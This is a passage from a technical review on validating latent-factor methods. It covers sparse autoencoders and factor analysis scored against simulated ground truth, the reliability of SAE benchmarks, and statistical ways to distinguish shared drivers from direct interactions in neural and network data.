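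The four SAE designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active factors. TopK keeps the 20 largest factor activations on each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the number of active factors can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each factor. Matryoshka trains a nested series of dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations without the later factors.

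When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a fitted direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Since TopK succeeded on the same data, the activations must have contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs must have failed because of their training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is a guess, and it is slightly surprising because the true number of active features varied between inputs, as it can in BatchTopK but not in TopK.

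In a more realistic version, the features' probabilities of being active ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features while the others recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The distribution of feature frequencies explains much of the gap between how well the SAEs reconstruct the data and how many features they recover. Under the formula used to generate the probabilities, the most frequent 7 percent of features account for half of all feature activity, and the most frequent 9 percent account for 59 percent. Because the features have similar strengths, these groups account for about the same shares of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of the variance while missing more than 90 percent of the features. TopK recovered about five times as many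 features as the other designs but explained no more variance, so comparing explained variance would not have identified the better SAE.

### Adding correlation and hierarchy

Independent features are unrealistic, since properties of text occur together and some are special cases of others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger simulation with both kinds of dependence. It has 16,384 features in 768 units, and about 34 are active on each input.

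To decide which features are active, the simulation draws a Gaussian variable for each one and activates the feature if the variable exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets the feature's frequency. The Gaussian variables are correlated, with correlation matrix

Σ = FFᵀ + diag(δ),

where F has 16,384 rows and 25 columns. This is the covariance formula of factor analysis, with F as the loadings and δ as the unique variances. The simulation therefore has shared drivers at two levels. The features drive the units, and 25 hidden variables make the features active together. The benchmark's scores cover only the features, so they don't indicate whether any method could find the 25 variables behind them.

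The hierarchy consists of 128 trees containing 10,880 of the features. Each tree has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be active only if its parent is, only one of a parent's four children can be active at a time, and a child's strength rises with its parent's. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. The data has no private noise, but the features' directions overlap, which makes it harder to tell from the activations which features are active.

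Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 factors on 200 million simulated activations, because they assumed that language models also have more features than any SAE can hold. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, even though it reconstructed the activations poorly. Logistic regression classifiers trained on the activations with the true feature labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear classifier can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, so the difficulty is finding them without labels. The comparison favours the classifiers somewhat, because each had a threshold tuned for F1, while an SAE factor counted as active whenever it was above zero.

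These scores are not comparable with the recovery rates of 7 to 9 percent. For those rates, Korznikov and colleagues counted every true feature, including those no factor matched. SynthSAEBench scores each of the SAE's factors against the feature it matches best and averages the F1 scores, so features the SAE missed entirely don't lower the average.

Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of units from 256 to 1,536. With fewer units, the features' directions overlap more, and most designs explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell, apparently because it used chance overlaps between directions to reduce the error. Picking factors one at a time avoids the mistakes of a linear encoder in principle, but here the extra flexibility improved the fit and worsened recovery of the known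 factors.

#### The effect of correlation

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlation between features, explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, where many factors had stopped being active. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend. Their explanation is that an SAE can merge features that often occur together into one factor. This improves reconstruction but makes the factor a worse detector of either feature, so a better fit can be a sign of worse recovery.

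The effects were small, but the correlations were also small. In the standard setting, each entry of F is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, so the typical correlation between two features' Gaussian variables is only about 0.05. Raising the scale parameter to 0.25, the highest value tested, would not have increased it much, because the program shrinks all the loadings if any feature's shared variance would come too close to 1. By a rough calculation, this limits the typical correlation to about 0.08. The experiment therefore doesn't test drivers as strongly correlated as snow and skis. Parents and children in the trees depend on each other much more strongly, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the hierarchy and the overlapping directions probably outweigh the effect of the added correlation.

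MCC and F1 can also move in opposite directions. When features varied more in strength, MCC rose for every SAE and F1 fell. Strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. An analyst might prefer the SAE with the higher MCC for identifying the drivers and the one with the higher F1 for detecting them on particular inputs.

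### Whether standard benchmarks track recovery

Researchers can't compute MCC or F1 against true features on a real language model, so they use indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked several of these tests by training SAEs with some parts fixed at or near random values. The dictionary directions stayed random in one version and the encoder's directions in another, while in a third the dictionary directions could move only slightly from their random start. If the indirect tests measured whether an SAE had learned real features, these versions should have done much worse than ordinary SAEs.

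On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the restricted SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few factors, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's answers. The difference in explained variance was larger, at 0.79 against 0.85.

The SAEs with slightly movable directions could have partly learned real features. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to the starting one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 0.6 is far above chance. The versions with completely fixed parts are therefore cleaner controls.

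Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the indirect measures on SynthSAEBench, where the right answer is available. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and added three deliberately damaged ones. He also built a perfect SAE by hand from the 4,096 most frequent true features and their exact values. He then checked whether SAEs with a higher MCC or F1 also scored higher on simulated versions of three benchmarks:

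- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few of the SAE's factors to detect a concept.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the factors that matter most to the classifier for one concept, and measures how much more that classifier suffers than classifiers for related concepts.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, then removes the factors tied to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

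The rank correlations with MCC depended heavily on how many factors each benchmark used. The sparse probing results in the table are for tasks that combine features inside and outside the SAE's range.

| Benchmark | Few factors | More factors | Most factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

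Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well. As a control, Chanin included concepts based on rare features that the SAEs had no room for, and on these the correlation between sparse probing accuracy and MCC was weak or negative, as expected. But sparse probing does not separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 factors, accuracy on single features was above 99 percent for almost every SAE, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

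TPP had no relationship with MCC at its standard setting of 10 factors, and its correlation with F1 was −0.69. SCR looked better at the same setting, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A plausible reason is that a perfect SAE represents the unwanted concept with a single factor, so removing ten also removes nine unrelated ones. That would also explain why SCR became worse when it removed hundreds of factors.

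The two benchmarks also failed on a real language model. When Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and removed 500 factors, both scores declined during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

Some indirect measures cannot be checked on simulated data, because interpretability ratings need real text and RAVEL needs a real language model. Three of the four tasks on which mixtures of factor analyzers beat SAEs came from RAVEL, so that comparison has still not been checked against known features. SynthSAEBench also assumes that features are fixed directions, so a benchmark that works on it could fail on a language model whose features are not.

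### The scale of the units

An SAE minimizes squared error, so units with large values have more influence on what it learns. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies this effect near the readout, the linear map from a network's last hidden layer to its output scores. The readout amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and leaves another unchanged, errors that were the same size before the readout differ by a factor of 10,000 after it, once squared.

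Their simulation has 16 random feature directions in eight dimensions, with two features active on each input. The dimensions are then multiplied by different gains before the SAE sees the data. The average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching fell as the ratio of the largest to the smallest gain increased:

| Ratio of gains | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

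Dividing by the gains before training restored recovery to 0.91 in every case. With 16 random directions in eight dimensions, the best one-to-one matching would average about 0.5 by chance, so the lowest score, at a ratio of 100, means the SAE had learned almost nothing about the true directions, even though the scaled data contained the same information as the unscaled data.

Changing only the error measure solves just part of the problem. In a separate experiment with less data and shorter training, recovery at a ratio of 100 was 0.48 with the gains left in and 0.82 with them removed. When Xiao and Wilson kept the scaled inputs but corrected the weighting of the errors, recovery was 0.63. The rest of the loss came from the effect of the scaled inputs on training.

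Removing the gains can worsen recovery. Xiao and Wilson also generated features in the scaled space, which made the gains part of the features' geometry. At a gain ratio of 100, an SAE trained with the gains scored 0.84, and one trained without them scored 0.48. Recovery was best when the SAE was trained in the space where the features originated, but in a real network nobody knows which space that is.

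The geometry of the data can hint at whether removing the gains will raise or lower F1. Xiao and Wilson fitted a formula that uses only the activations and the number of active features, then applied it to 12 new settings with three repetitions each. It predicted the direction of the change correctly in all 36 cases. However, all the cases came from the same family of simulations, and whitening the data gave a higher F1 than removing the gains in 34 of them.

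The true features of a language model are unknown, so Xiao and Wilson compared the SAEs in three small models on reconstruction and on detecting labels, such as a text's topic, from single factors. SAEs trained without the gains reconstructed the unscaled activations better in all 18 combinations of model, text collection and sparsity, while those trained with the gains reconstructed the output scores better in 17. Each kind of SAE thus tended to do best on the error it was trained to reduce, so we can't tell from these results which kind of SAE found factors closer to the true features. Neither kind was consistently better at detecting labels in the two models reserved for that test.

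Factor analysis doesn't depend on the units' scale, but it couldn't recover the features in this simulation either. For eight units, the Ledermann bound allows at most four factors, and the simulation has 16.

### Motor neurons with two common inputs

Biologists have run similar tests in which there are far fewer drivers than units. Many motor neurons, the nerve cells that make muscle fibres contract, receive common input from the brain and the senses. In *Two motor neuron synergies, invariant across ankle joint angles*, Levine, Avrillon and colleagues (2023) first used 100 simulated motor neurons to test whether PCA could recover the mix of common inputs to each cell.

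The simulation had two uncorrelated common inputs. Of the 100 simulated cells, 20 received only the first input, 20 received only the second, and 60 received mixtures that ranged from 99 percent of the first to 99 percent of the second. Each cell also received independent input with the same variance as the common input. The cells responded with electrical pulses, which the researchers smoothed into firing rates before applying PCA.

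The first two components explained 69 to 72 percent of the variance, and further components added little. Each cell's weights on these two components form a vector, and the vectors of cells with similar inputs should point in similar directions. For every pair of cells, Levine and colleagues compared the angle between the vectors with the true difference in input mix. The angle explained most of the variation in that difference, with an adjusted R² of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92 in three simulations that varied the strength of one input.

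This is good evidence that PCA can recover the relative mix of inputs even when the cells convert their input to pulses nonlinearly. It doesn't show that either component matched one of the two inputs. Rotating the components turns all the cells' vectors together and leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the R², like the subspace angle, would be the same for any rotation.

The researchers also tested simple pairwise correlation. About 11 percent of pairs were significantly correlated at some input strengths and not at others, even though each cell's input mix stayed the same. So whether two units correlate significantly can depend on how active a driver is in a particular dataset, as well as on whether the units share it.

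#### A test with factor analysis

Duan, Kizyte and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of motor unit synergies in the synergetic ankle plantarflexors*, used factor analysis itself in a comparable simulation. They simulated 300 motor neurons in three groups of 100. One group received one common input, another received a second common input uncorrelated with the first, and the third received an equal mixture of both. As in the earlier simulation, every neuron also received independent input with the same variance as the common input.

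They fitted two factors to five seconds of smoothed activity and calculated each cell's correlation with both. If one correlation was at least 50 percent larger than the other, the cell went into that factor's group. Otherwise it went into the mixed group. Unlike the angles, this rule depends on the rotation, because two rotated factors would each correlate with cells from every group. Over 500 repetitions, accuracy averaged 98.0 and 98.3 percent for the two single-input groups and 80.2 percent for the mixed group, where it also varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

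The results show that factor analysis can find individual drivers, and not just their subspace, when many units respond to only one driver each. But the simulated data were easier to analyze than the real recordings. Duan and colleagues chose the 50 percent rule because it gave the best accuracy in the simulation, and they simulated 100 cells per group, while their recordings typically yielded about 10 per muscle. They also point out that the rule could misclassify a cell that received 20 percent of one input and 80 percent of the other, but the simulation contained no such cells.

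These successes don't show that PCA and factor analysis are better than SAEs, because the motor-neuron simulations had at least 50 units for every driver, whereas those of Korznikov and colleagues had 32 drivers for every unit. A layer of a language model could contain a few broad drivers, such as the language of the text, along with thousands of narrow ones, and no simulation described here combines the two.

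### Trained networks as an alternative

Lindsay argues that trained artificial networks test analysis methods better than synthetic data with a known answer. One of her reasons is that people who know the answer in advance may let it guide their analysis, then credit the method with finding it. Another is that people design synthetic data around the kinds of structure they already expect. A method that does well on such data may be good only at finding simple structure, and real networks may work in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

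The 50 percent rule of Duan and colleagues illustrates the first concern, since the known answer helped determine the method. SynthSAEBench illustrates the second, since its features are fixed directions that add up, which is the structure SAEs are designed to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement. If an SAE fails when its assumptions hold, there is little reason to expect it to succeed when they don't, so failures on simulated data are more informative than successes.

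Nobody knows the true factors of a trained network, so Lindsay's proposal can't score a method by how well it recovers them. She instead judges a method by the experiments it leads to. Her four grades, from lowest to highest, are results that nobody can interpret, results that suggest an intuition, results that suggest a specific experiment, and results that such an experiment confirms. She says researchers should choose the methods and networks in advance and report every outcome, so that failures are published too. Her list of methods to test includes latent factor models.

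In her hypothetical example, a network classifies handwritten digits with several kinds of visual noise added. The researcher uses a variant of PCA to look for components that vary only with the digit or only with the type of noise. Removing any components that vary with the noise from the activations should then help the network classify the digits better.

A successful experiment of this kind would support the claim that the components carry information about noise, but it wouldn't show that each component was a separate driver. Removing a set of components removes the whole subspace they span, so any rotation of them within that subspace would give the same improvement. Unlike this experiment, a simulation can show that a method found the wrong axes.

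Chanin mentions earlier work that evaluated SAEs on networks trained to play Othello and chess. The activations come from real training, and researchers can still score the factors against known properties of the board state. However, these properties describe the input, and a network may not represent each square separately, so a factor that matches no single square could still be correct.

### Simulations without interaction between units

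In all the simulations in this section, units correlate only because they share drivers. In the SAE tests, every activation is a weighted sum of features. In the motor-neuron tests, each cell receives common input and its own independent input, but nothing from the other cells. The features of SynthSAEBench affect one another, since a child feature can't be active without its parent, but no unit affects another.

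These tests therefore can't show whether a method distinguishes a shared driver from direct interaction. A method that attributes every correlation to a shared driver will never be wrong about the type of cause in such data. An R² of 0.91 or an accuracy of 98 percent shows that the method can recover drivers when they are the only source of correlation, but not what it would infer if some cells excited each other.

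How much this matters depends on which units the analyst includes. Units in the same layer of a feedforward network generally don't act on each other, so simulations without connections are a fair model of a single layer, but a poor one of a recurrent network or of several layers pooled together, as in the ICA study of GPT-2. Tests for those cases would need simulated units with known connections, including some units that correlate without any shared driver.

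## Telling a shared driver from direct interaction by statistics

When units can act on one another, shared drivers and direct interaction can produce the same covariance matrix. Separating them requires assumptions about the number of links and drivers, or statistics beyond the covariances.

### Two explanations for the same correlations

In the earlier four-unit example, one factor explained all the correlations, and the products r12 r34, r13 r24 and r14 r23 all equalled 0.3024. If the correlation between units 1 and 2 rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and the other five stay the same, r12 r34 becomes 0.344 and the other two products remain 0.302, so one factor can no longer explain all the correlations.

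A direct link from unit 1 to unit 2 would explain the increase:

x1 = 0.9z + e1
x2 = 0.526x1 + 0.326z + e2

The factor's total effect on unit 2 is still 0.526 × 0.9 + 0.326 = 0.8, so unit 2's correlations with units 3 and 4 don't change. Its correlation with unit 1 is 0.526 + 0.326 × 0.9 = 0.82. If e2 has variance 0.307, the total variance of unit 2 remains 1.

A second factor, independent of the first, would explain the increase equally well. Its loadings would be 0.316 on units 1 and 2 and zero on the others. This adds 0.316² = 0.10 to the covariance of the two units and lowers their unique variances from 0.19 and 0.36 to 0.09 and 0.26. A link in the opposite direction, from unit 2 to unit 1 with a strength of 0.278, would also explain it. If everything is Gaussian, all three arrangements produce the same distribution, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

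Data from more units can help distinguish a shared driver from direct interaction. A second factor that affects two units creates one extra covariance, which a single link can match. If the factor affects ten units, it creates 45 extra covariances from only ten loadings, and direct interaction would generally need 45 links with exactly the right strengths to match them. Most analysts would then prefer the factor because it is simpler, but the data don't rule out the links.

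### The same ambiguity for on-off units

For units that are either on or off, the equivalence is exact in every statistic, even without a Gaussian assumption. Let sᵢ be +1 if unit i is on and −1 if it is off. In the pairwise model, which physicists call the Ising model, the probability of a pattern s is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between units i and j. Suppose that Jᵢⱼ = wᵢwⱼ for some vector w. Since sᵢ² is always 1, the sum differs from (w·s)²/2 only by a constant, so the probability is proportional to exp((w·s)²/2).

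For a standard Gaussian variable z and any number t, the average of exp(tz) is exp(t²/2). Setting t = w·s gives

exp((w·s)²/2) = E[exp(z w·s)] = E[exp(z w₁s₁) × … × exp(z wₚsₚ)],

where E is the average over z. For a fixed z, the right-hand side is a product with one term per unit, so the units are independent given z. A network with a coupling between every pair of units therefore has the same distribution as a network with no couplings and one hidden variable. With two units and weights of 0.6, each pattern in which the units agree is exp(0.72) = 2.05 times as likely as each one in which they differ, on either reading.

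In the equivalent model, the hidden variable's density is a Gaussian curve multiplied by a factor of cosh(wᵢz) for each unit and then rescaled, so the variable isn't Gaussian. If the squared weights add up to more than 1, the density has two peaks, and the hidden variable acts somewhat like a switch.

The equivalence extends to other couplings. Changing the diagonal of J only adds a constant to the exponent, and with a suitable diagonal any J becomes a sum of at most p − 1 terms of the form wwᵀ. Every pairwise network of p units therefore has an exact equivalent with at most p − 1 hidden variables and no couplings between units. The two descriptions fit any data equally well, but one may need far fewer parts than the other.

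### Splitting the precision matrix

In Gaussian data, a zero in the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) means that two variables are independent given all the others (Drton and Maathuis, 2016, *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling*). *Latent Variable Graphical Model Selection via Convex Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky, 2012) uses this matrix to look for the simplest combination of direct links and hidden variables.

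Hidden variables change this matrix in a specific way. Suppose that the observed activations x and the hidden variables z are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and divide their joint precision matrix into blocks K_O for the observed units, K_H for the hidden variables and K_OH for the relations between the two, with K_HO as its transpose. The log density is, up to a constant,

−½ (xᵀK_O x + 2xᵀK_OH z + zᵀK_H z).

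Completing the square in z and integrating z out leaves

−½ xᵀ(K_O − K_OH K_H⁻¹K_HO)x.

The precision matrix of the observed units alone is therefore S − L, where S = K_O and L = K_OH K_H⁻¹K_HO. (S no longer stands for the sample covariance matrix.) The off-diagonal entries of S represent direct links between observed units, with the hidden variables held fixed. L contains the effect of the hidden variables, and its rank is at most the number of hidden variables.

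Factor analysis is the special case with no direct links. Its units are independent given the factors, so S is diagonal and equal to Ψ⁻¹. The other blocks are K_OH = −Ψ⁻¹W and K_H = I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W, which gives

S − L = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹W(I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹.

The precision matrix is the inverse of WWᵀ + Ψ, the covariance matrix of the factor model. In the original four-unit example, it has no zeros. Its entry is −1.23 for units 1 and 2 and −0.15 for units 3 and 4. Treating every nonzero entry between two units as a direct interaction would give six interactions, although the example has none.

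When r12 is 0.82, the two explanations correspond to different splits of the same matrix. With the direct link, S has an entry of −1.71 for units 1 and 2, and L has rank one. With the second factor, S is diagonal and L has rank two.

#### Choosing a split

To choose among the possible splits, Chandrasekaran and colleagues minimize

−log det(S − L) + tr((S − L)Σ̂) + λ(γ‖S‖₁ + tr L),

where Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix, S − L must be positive definite and L must have no negative eigenvalues. The first two terms measure the misfit to the data, as in factor analysis. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, and penalizing it pushes weak links to exactly zero. The trace of L is the sum of its eigenvalues, and penalizing it favours few hidden variables. The constant λ sets the total penalty and γ the balance between links and hidden variables. The problem is convex, so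 it has no inferior local optima in which the algorithm could get stuck, unlike the likelihood in factor analysis.

The result can be correct only if the true S and L don't resemble each other. Each unit must have few direct links, and the effect of the hidden variables must spread over many units. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure the first condition with μ, which is at most the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of S. They measure the second with ξ, which equals 1 if the hidden effects include one that falls on a single unit, and drops to about √(h/p) if h hidden variables affect all p units about equally. If μξ is below 1/2, no small change in the hidden effects can cancel a small change in the links, so the split is at least locally unique.

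With 1,000 units and 10 hidden variables, ξ is about 0.1 at best. The condition then allows four nonzero entries per row of S, which are the diagonal entry and three links to other units. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with somewhat more links. In the four-unit example, one link makes μ equal to 2 and ξ is at least about 0.5, so the condition fails. This is the correct result, because two explanations fit equally well.

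The program is guaranteed to find the right links and the right number of hidden variables only if a stricter version of this condition holds and neither the links nor the hidden effects are too weak. If each unit has a limited number of links, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of units. It is easy to collect that many activations from a language model, so the structural conditions are the bigger obstacle for these models.

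Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the program on 36 simulated units. In two versions, the direct links formed a ring, with two or three hidden variables. In the third, they formed a grid, with one hidden variable. Each hidden variable affected a random 80 percent of the units. Given enough samples, the program recovered the sign of every link and the number of hidden variables, as the theory predicts. But the simulations were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, since each unit had at most four direct links and each hidden variable affected most of the units.

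They also applied the method to monthly stock returns of 84 companies, where the true causes are unknown. A model without hidden variables needed 646 direct links. A model with five hidden variables needed only 135, and it fit the data more closely (a divergence of 17.7 instead of 44.4) with fewer parameters. The strongest remaining links joined companies such as AT&T and Verizon. Market-wide movements would plausibly create hundreds of apparent links, but the link between AT&T and Verizon could also come from a narrower shared driver, such as news about telephone companies.

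Units in the same layer of a feedforward network can't act on each other, so a link in S between them can only come from a narrow driver.

#### Dense interaction

The split fails if units interact densely, because the method could mistake a densely connected group of units for the effect of a hidden variable, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn. In the earlier network of 100 units with one common input, the precision matrix has the same small entry, −1/101, for every pair. A network with no common input and 4,950 weak links, each with a partial correlation of 0.01, would have exactly the same covariance matrix. The program would report one hidden variable in both cases, which would be wrong for the second network.

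Mutual inhibition is easier to recognize. In a one-factor model, the product of the three correlations among any three units can't be negative, because each unit's loading appears in it twice. A single linear driver therefore can't produce negative correlations between all three pairs. If every pair among p units has the same negative correlation, a factor model needs at least p − 1 factors to reproduce it. When an analysis keeps finding more factors of similar size, the cause may be competition among the units, such as when layer normalization forces a slight negative correlation among the units in a layer.

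#### Links that are not connections

Even with no hidden variables, a nonzero entry in the precision matrix doesn't necessarily indicate a connection. Suppose x1, x2 and e are independent with variance 1, and a third unit computes x3 = x1 + x2 + e. Units 1 and 2 are uncorrelated and neither affects the other, but their entry in the precision matrix is 1, and their partial correlation given unit 3 is −0.5. If x3 is known, a high x1 makes a low x2 more likely. Drton and Maathuis describe the general rule that two causes of the same variable are linked in the undirected graph. In a network with several layers, this would link many pairs of early units that feed the same later unit.

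Some researchers therefore use the split only as a first step. In *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the sparse and low-rank parts together to list candidate links, then run a separate algorithm to find which are causal and in which direction. They prove that the list contains every true link if the system is linear and Gaussian and no effects cancel exactly. On data with hidden confounders, the method's main benefit was speed. It cut an existing algorithm's running time by 77 percent and improved its accuracy by 3.1 percent.

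Ma and colleagues also found that the graphical lasso, a standard method that models only direct links, failed in 25 of 33 tests because the covariance matrix was nearly non-invertible. In the wide layers of language models, the covariance matrix of the pre-activations is not invertible at all, so an analyst would have to select fewer units or reduce the dimension first.

### A test with hidden inputs and known connections

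A fair test needs simulated units that have both hidden inputs and connections among themselves. Lin, Das and colleagues (2017) simulated a circuit of this kind, with 50 observed neurons and 10 hidden ones, to test *Differential Covariance*, a method for estimating connections from recordings of neurons' voltages. Each observed neuron sent input to the neurons three and four places further along, and each hidden neuron sent input to many observed ones.

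Correlation can suggest three kinds of false connection in such a circuit. Two neurons may share input from an observed neuron, they may form the ends of a chain that runs through a third neuron, or they may share input from a hidden neuron. The method addresses these errors in three steps:

1. It computes the covariance between each neuron's rate of change in voltage and every other neuron's voltage. The rate of change is a better guide to the current that is entering a neuron than the voltage, which has accumulated over time.
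2. It removes the part of each covariance that the other observed neurons can explain, to eliminate chains.
3. It splits the resulting matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part, and keeps the sparse part as the estimate of the connections.

The scores below, from one setting of the simulation, measure how well each method ranks true connections above each kind of false one. A score of 1 means every true connection had a stronger estimate than every false one of that kind, and 0.5 is chance. The third column of scores is for the sparse-plus-low-rank split applied to the ordinary precision matrix.

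| Source of false connections | Covariance | Precision matrix | Precision matrix, split | Differential covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed common input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Chain | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hidden common input | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Splitting the precision matrix worked well for the hidden inputs, which affected many neurons. It failed on pairs that shared an observed input, where every false connection had a stronger estimate than every true one. Each observed neuron in this circuit fed only two others, so its effect was as narrow as that of a direct link. Accounting for the shared input's voltage at the same moment evidently didn't remove its influence, probably because the two neurons' voltages also depended on its earlier activity.

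Differential covariance did much better, but its three steps didn't correct the errors as neatly as their design suggests. For observed common inputs, the score was 0.63 after the first step, fell to 0.35 after the second and rose to 0.88 after the third. With other simulation settings, the final score for these inputs was as low as 0.65.

In a more realistic simulation of the cortex and thalamus, splitting the precision matrix removed the true connections and kept the false ones. Differential covariance did about as well in that simulation as a generalized linear model, a common method that predicts each neuron's spikes from the activity of the other neurons. Differential covariance did better than the generalized linear model when Lin and colleagues simulated calcium imaging of 50 neurons chosen from networks of 1,000, especially with little data.

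The method can't distinguish an excitatory connection from one neuron to another from an inhibitory connection in the reverse direction. In the calcium simulation, Lin and colleagues assumed that they knew exactly how voltage turns into fluorescence, and they found that reconstructing voltage from fluorescence was sensitive to noise. The first step also needs activity that changes continuously over time, so it doesn't apply to a single pass through a feedforward network. Recurrent networks have a time axis, so methods based on delays are possible there.

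### What higher-order correlations add

Another option is to look at higher-order correlations, which are patterns among three or more units that the activity rates and pairwise correlations don't imply. In *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010) calculated the higher-order correlations that common input produces in units that don't interact. In their model, each unit is active if its Gaussian input is positive, and every pair of inputs has the same correlation. ReLU units with Gaussian pre-activations behave in exactly this way if the analyst records only whether each unit is active.

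Macke and colleagues compared this population with a pairwise model that has the same activity rates and correlations. Correlations reduce the population's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its pattern of activity is. With five units, each active 10 percent of the time, and pairwise correlations of 0.1, the pairwise model accounted for 98.7 percent of this reduction. In the limit of a very large population, it accounted for only 57 percent. So even when no unit acts on another, a model made entirely of direct couplings can fit a small group of units almost perfectly but fit a large one poorly.

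The size of the higher-order correlations also depends strongly on the pairwise ones. With five units, raising the pairwise correlation from 0.05 to 0.1 made the higher-order correlations about ten times as large. They vanish for three units that are each active half the time, because the on and off states are then symmetric and the pairwise correlations determine the probability of every pattern. A pairwise model therefore fits common input to these three units exactly.

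In large populations, a shared driver and direct interaction differ most clearly in how many units are active at once. With common Gaussian input, this number varies continuously, and complete silence is the most likely state if the input correlation is above 0.5. In the pairwise model, its distribution has two peaks, one at low and one at high activity.

For on-off units, equal positive couplings give the same distribution as one hidden variable with no couplings, so this comparison can't separate common input from interaction. In a large population, the hidden variable's distribution has two peaks, which means the comparison is between a Gaussian driver and one that works like a switch. Higher-order correlations can help determine what distribution a driver would need, but they can't rule out interaction, because a model with interactions among three or more units can reproduce any of these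 patterns.

The frequency with which three units are active together isn't a simple sign of common input either. Macke and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that common input should make such triplets more frequent than the pairwise correlations imply. In their model, triplets were slightly less frequent than those correlations imply.

### The dispute over "direct dependencies"

A good statistical fit can suggest more about causes than it establishes, as a recent dispute in neuroscience shows. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) reported that direct dependencies explain over 90 percent of the variability of neurons in the mouse hippocampus and visual cortex. "Direct" here means that each input contributes separately to the response, without interactions between inputs, and not that a connection has been shown to exist.

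The model predicts whether one neuron is active, y = 1, from whether the others are, x₁ to xₙ:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Among all models that match the neuron's activity rate and how often it is active together with each input, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes nothing further about combinations of inputs. It can represent a neuron that responds if either of two inputs is active, or only if both are. It can't represent exclusive or (XOR), where the neuron responds if exactly one is active.

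Lynn adds inputs one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the remaining entropy, and stops when the model correctly predicts the neuron's correlations with all the neurons left out. The variability explained is the fraction by which the model reduces the entropy of the neuron's activity:

| Recording | Neurons | Inputs needed (median) | Variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
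| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm brain | 128 | 5 | 62% |

In the hippocampus, the models also predicted 99.85 percent of triplet correlations within experimental error, and 99.6 percent of correlations at a delay of 0.1 seconds, although the fitting used neither. Models with the same number of randomly chosen inputs failed to predict many of the correlations.

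A strong shared driver would produce a similar result. Suppose 100 units each add private variation with variance 0.1 to a common input with variance 1. A linear model based on the other 99 units would then explain 91 percent of each unit's variance, even though no unit acts on another. Lynn acknowledges that the weights may reflect shared dependence on latent variables, such as unobserved neurons. He also shows that the method recovers the true couplings if the population is an Ising model. But every Ising model has an equivalent with hidden variables and no couplings between the units, so this result doesn't rule out a shared driver.

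#### The reply

Safaai and Sabatini (2026) reply in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*. They accept that the additive model predicts well but dispute that its success says much about how neurons combine their inputs. If the true response contains interactions that the model omits, the fit can absorb their effect into the weights of the individual inputs. For weak interactions with strengths λ, the fitted parameters shift by approximately

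I_FF⁻¹ I_FG λ,

where I_FF contains the covariances among the terms in the model and I_FG those between these terms and the omitted ones. Both are averages over the input patterns that happened to occur. The shift is zero only if the included and omitted terms are uncorrelated on those patterns.

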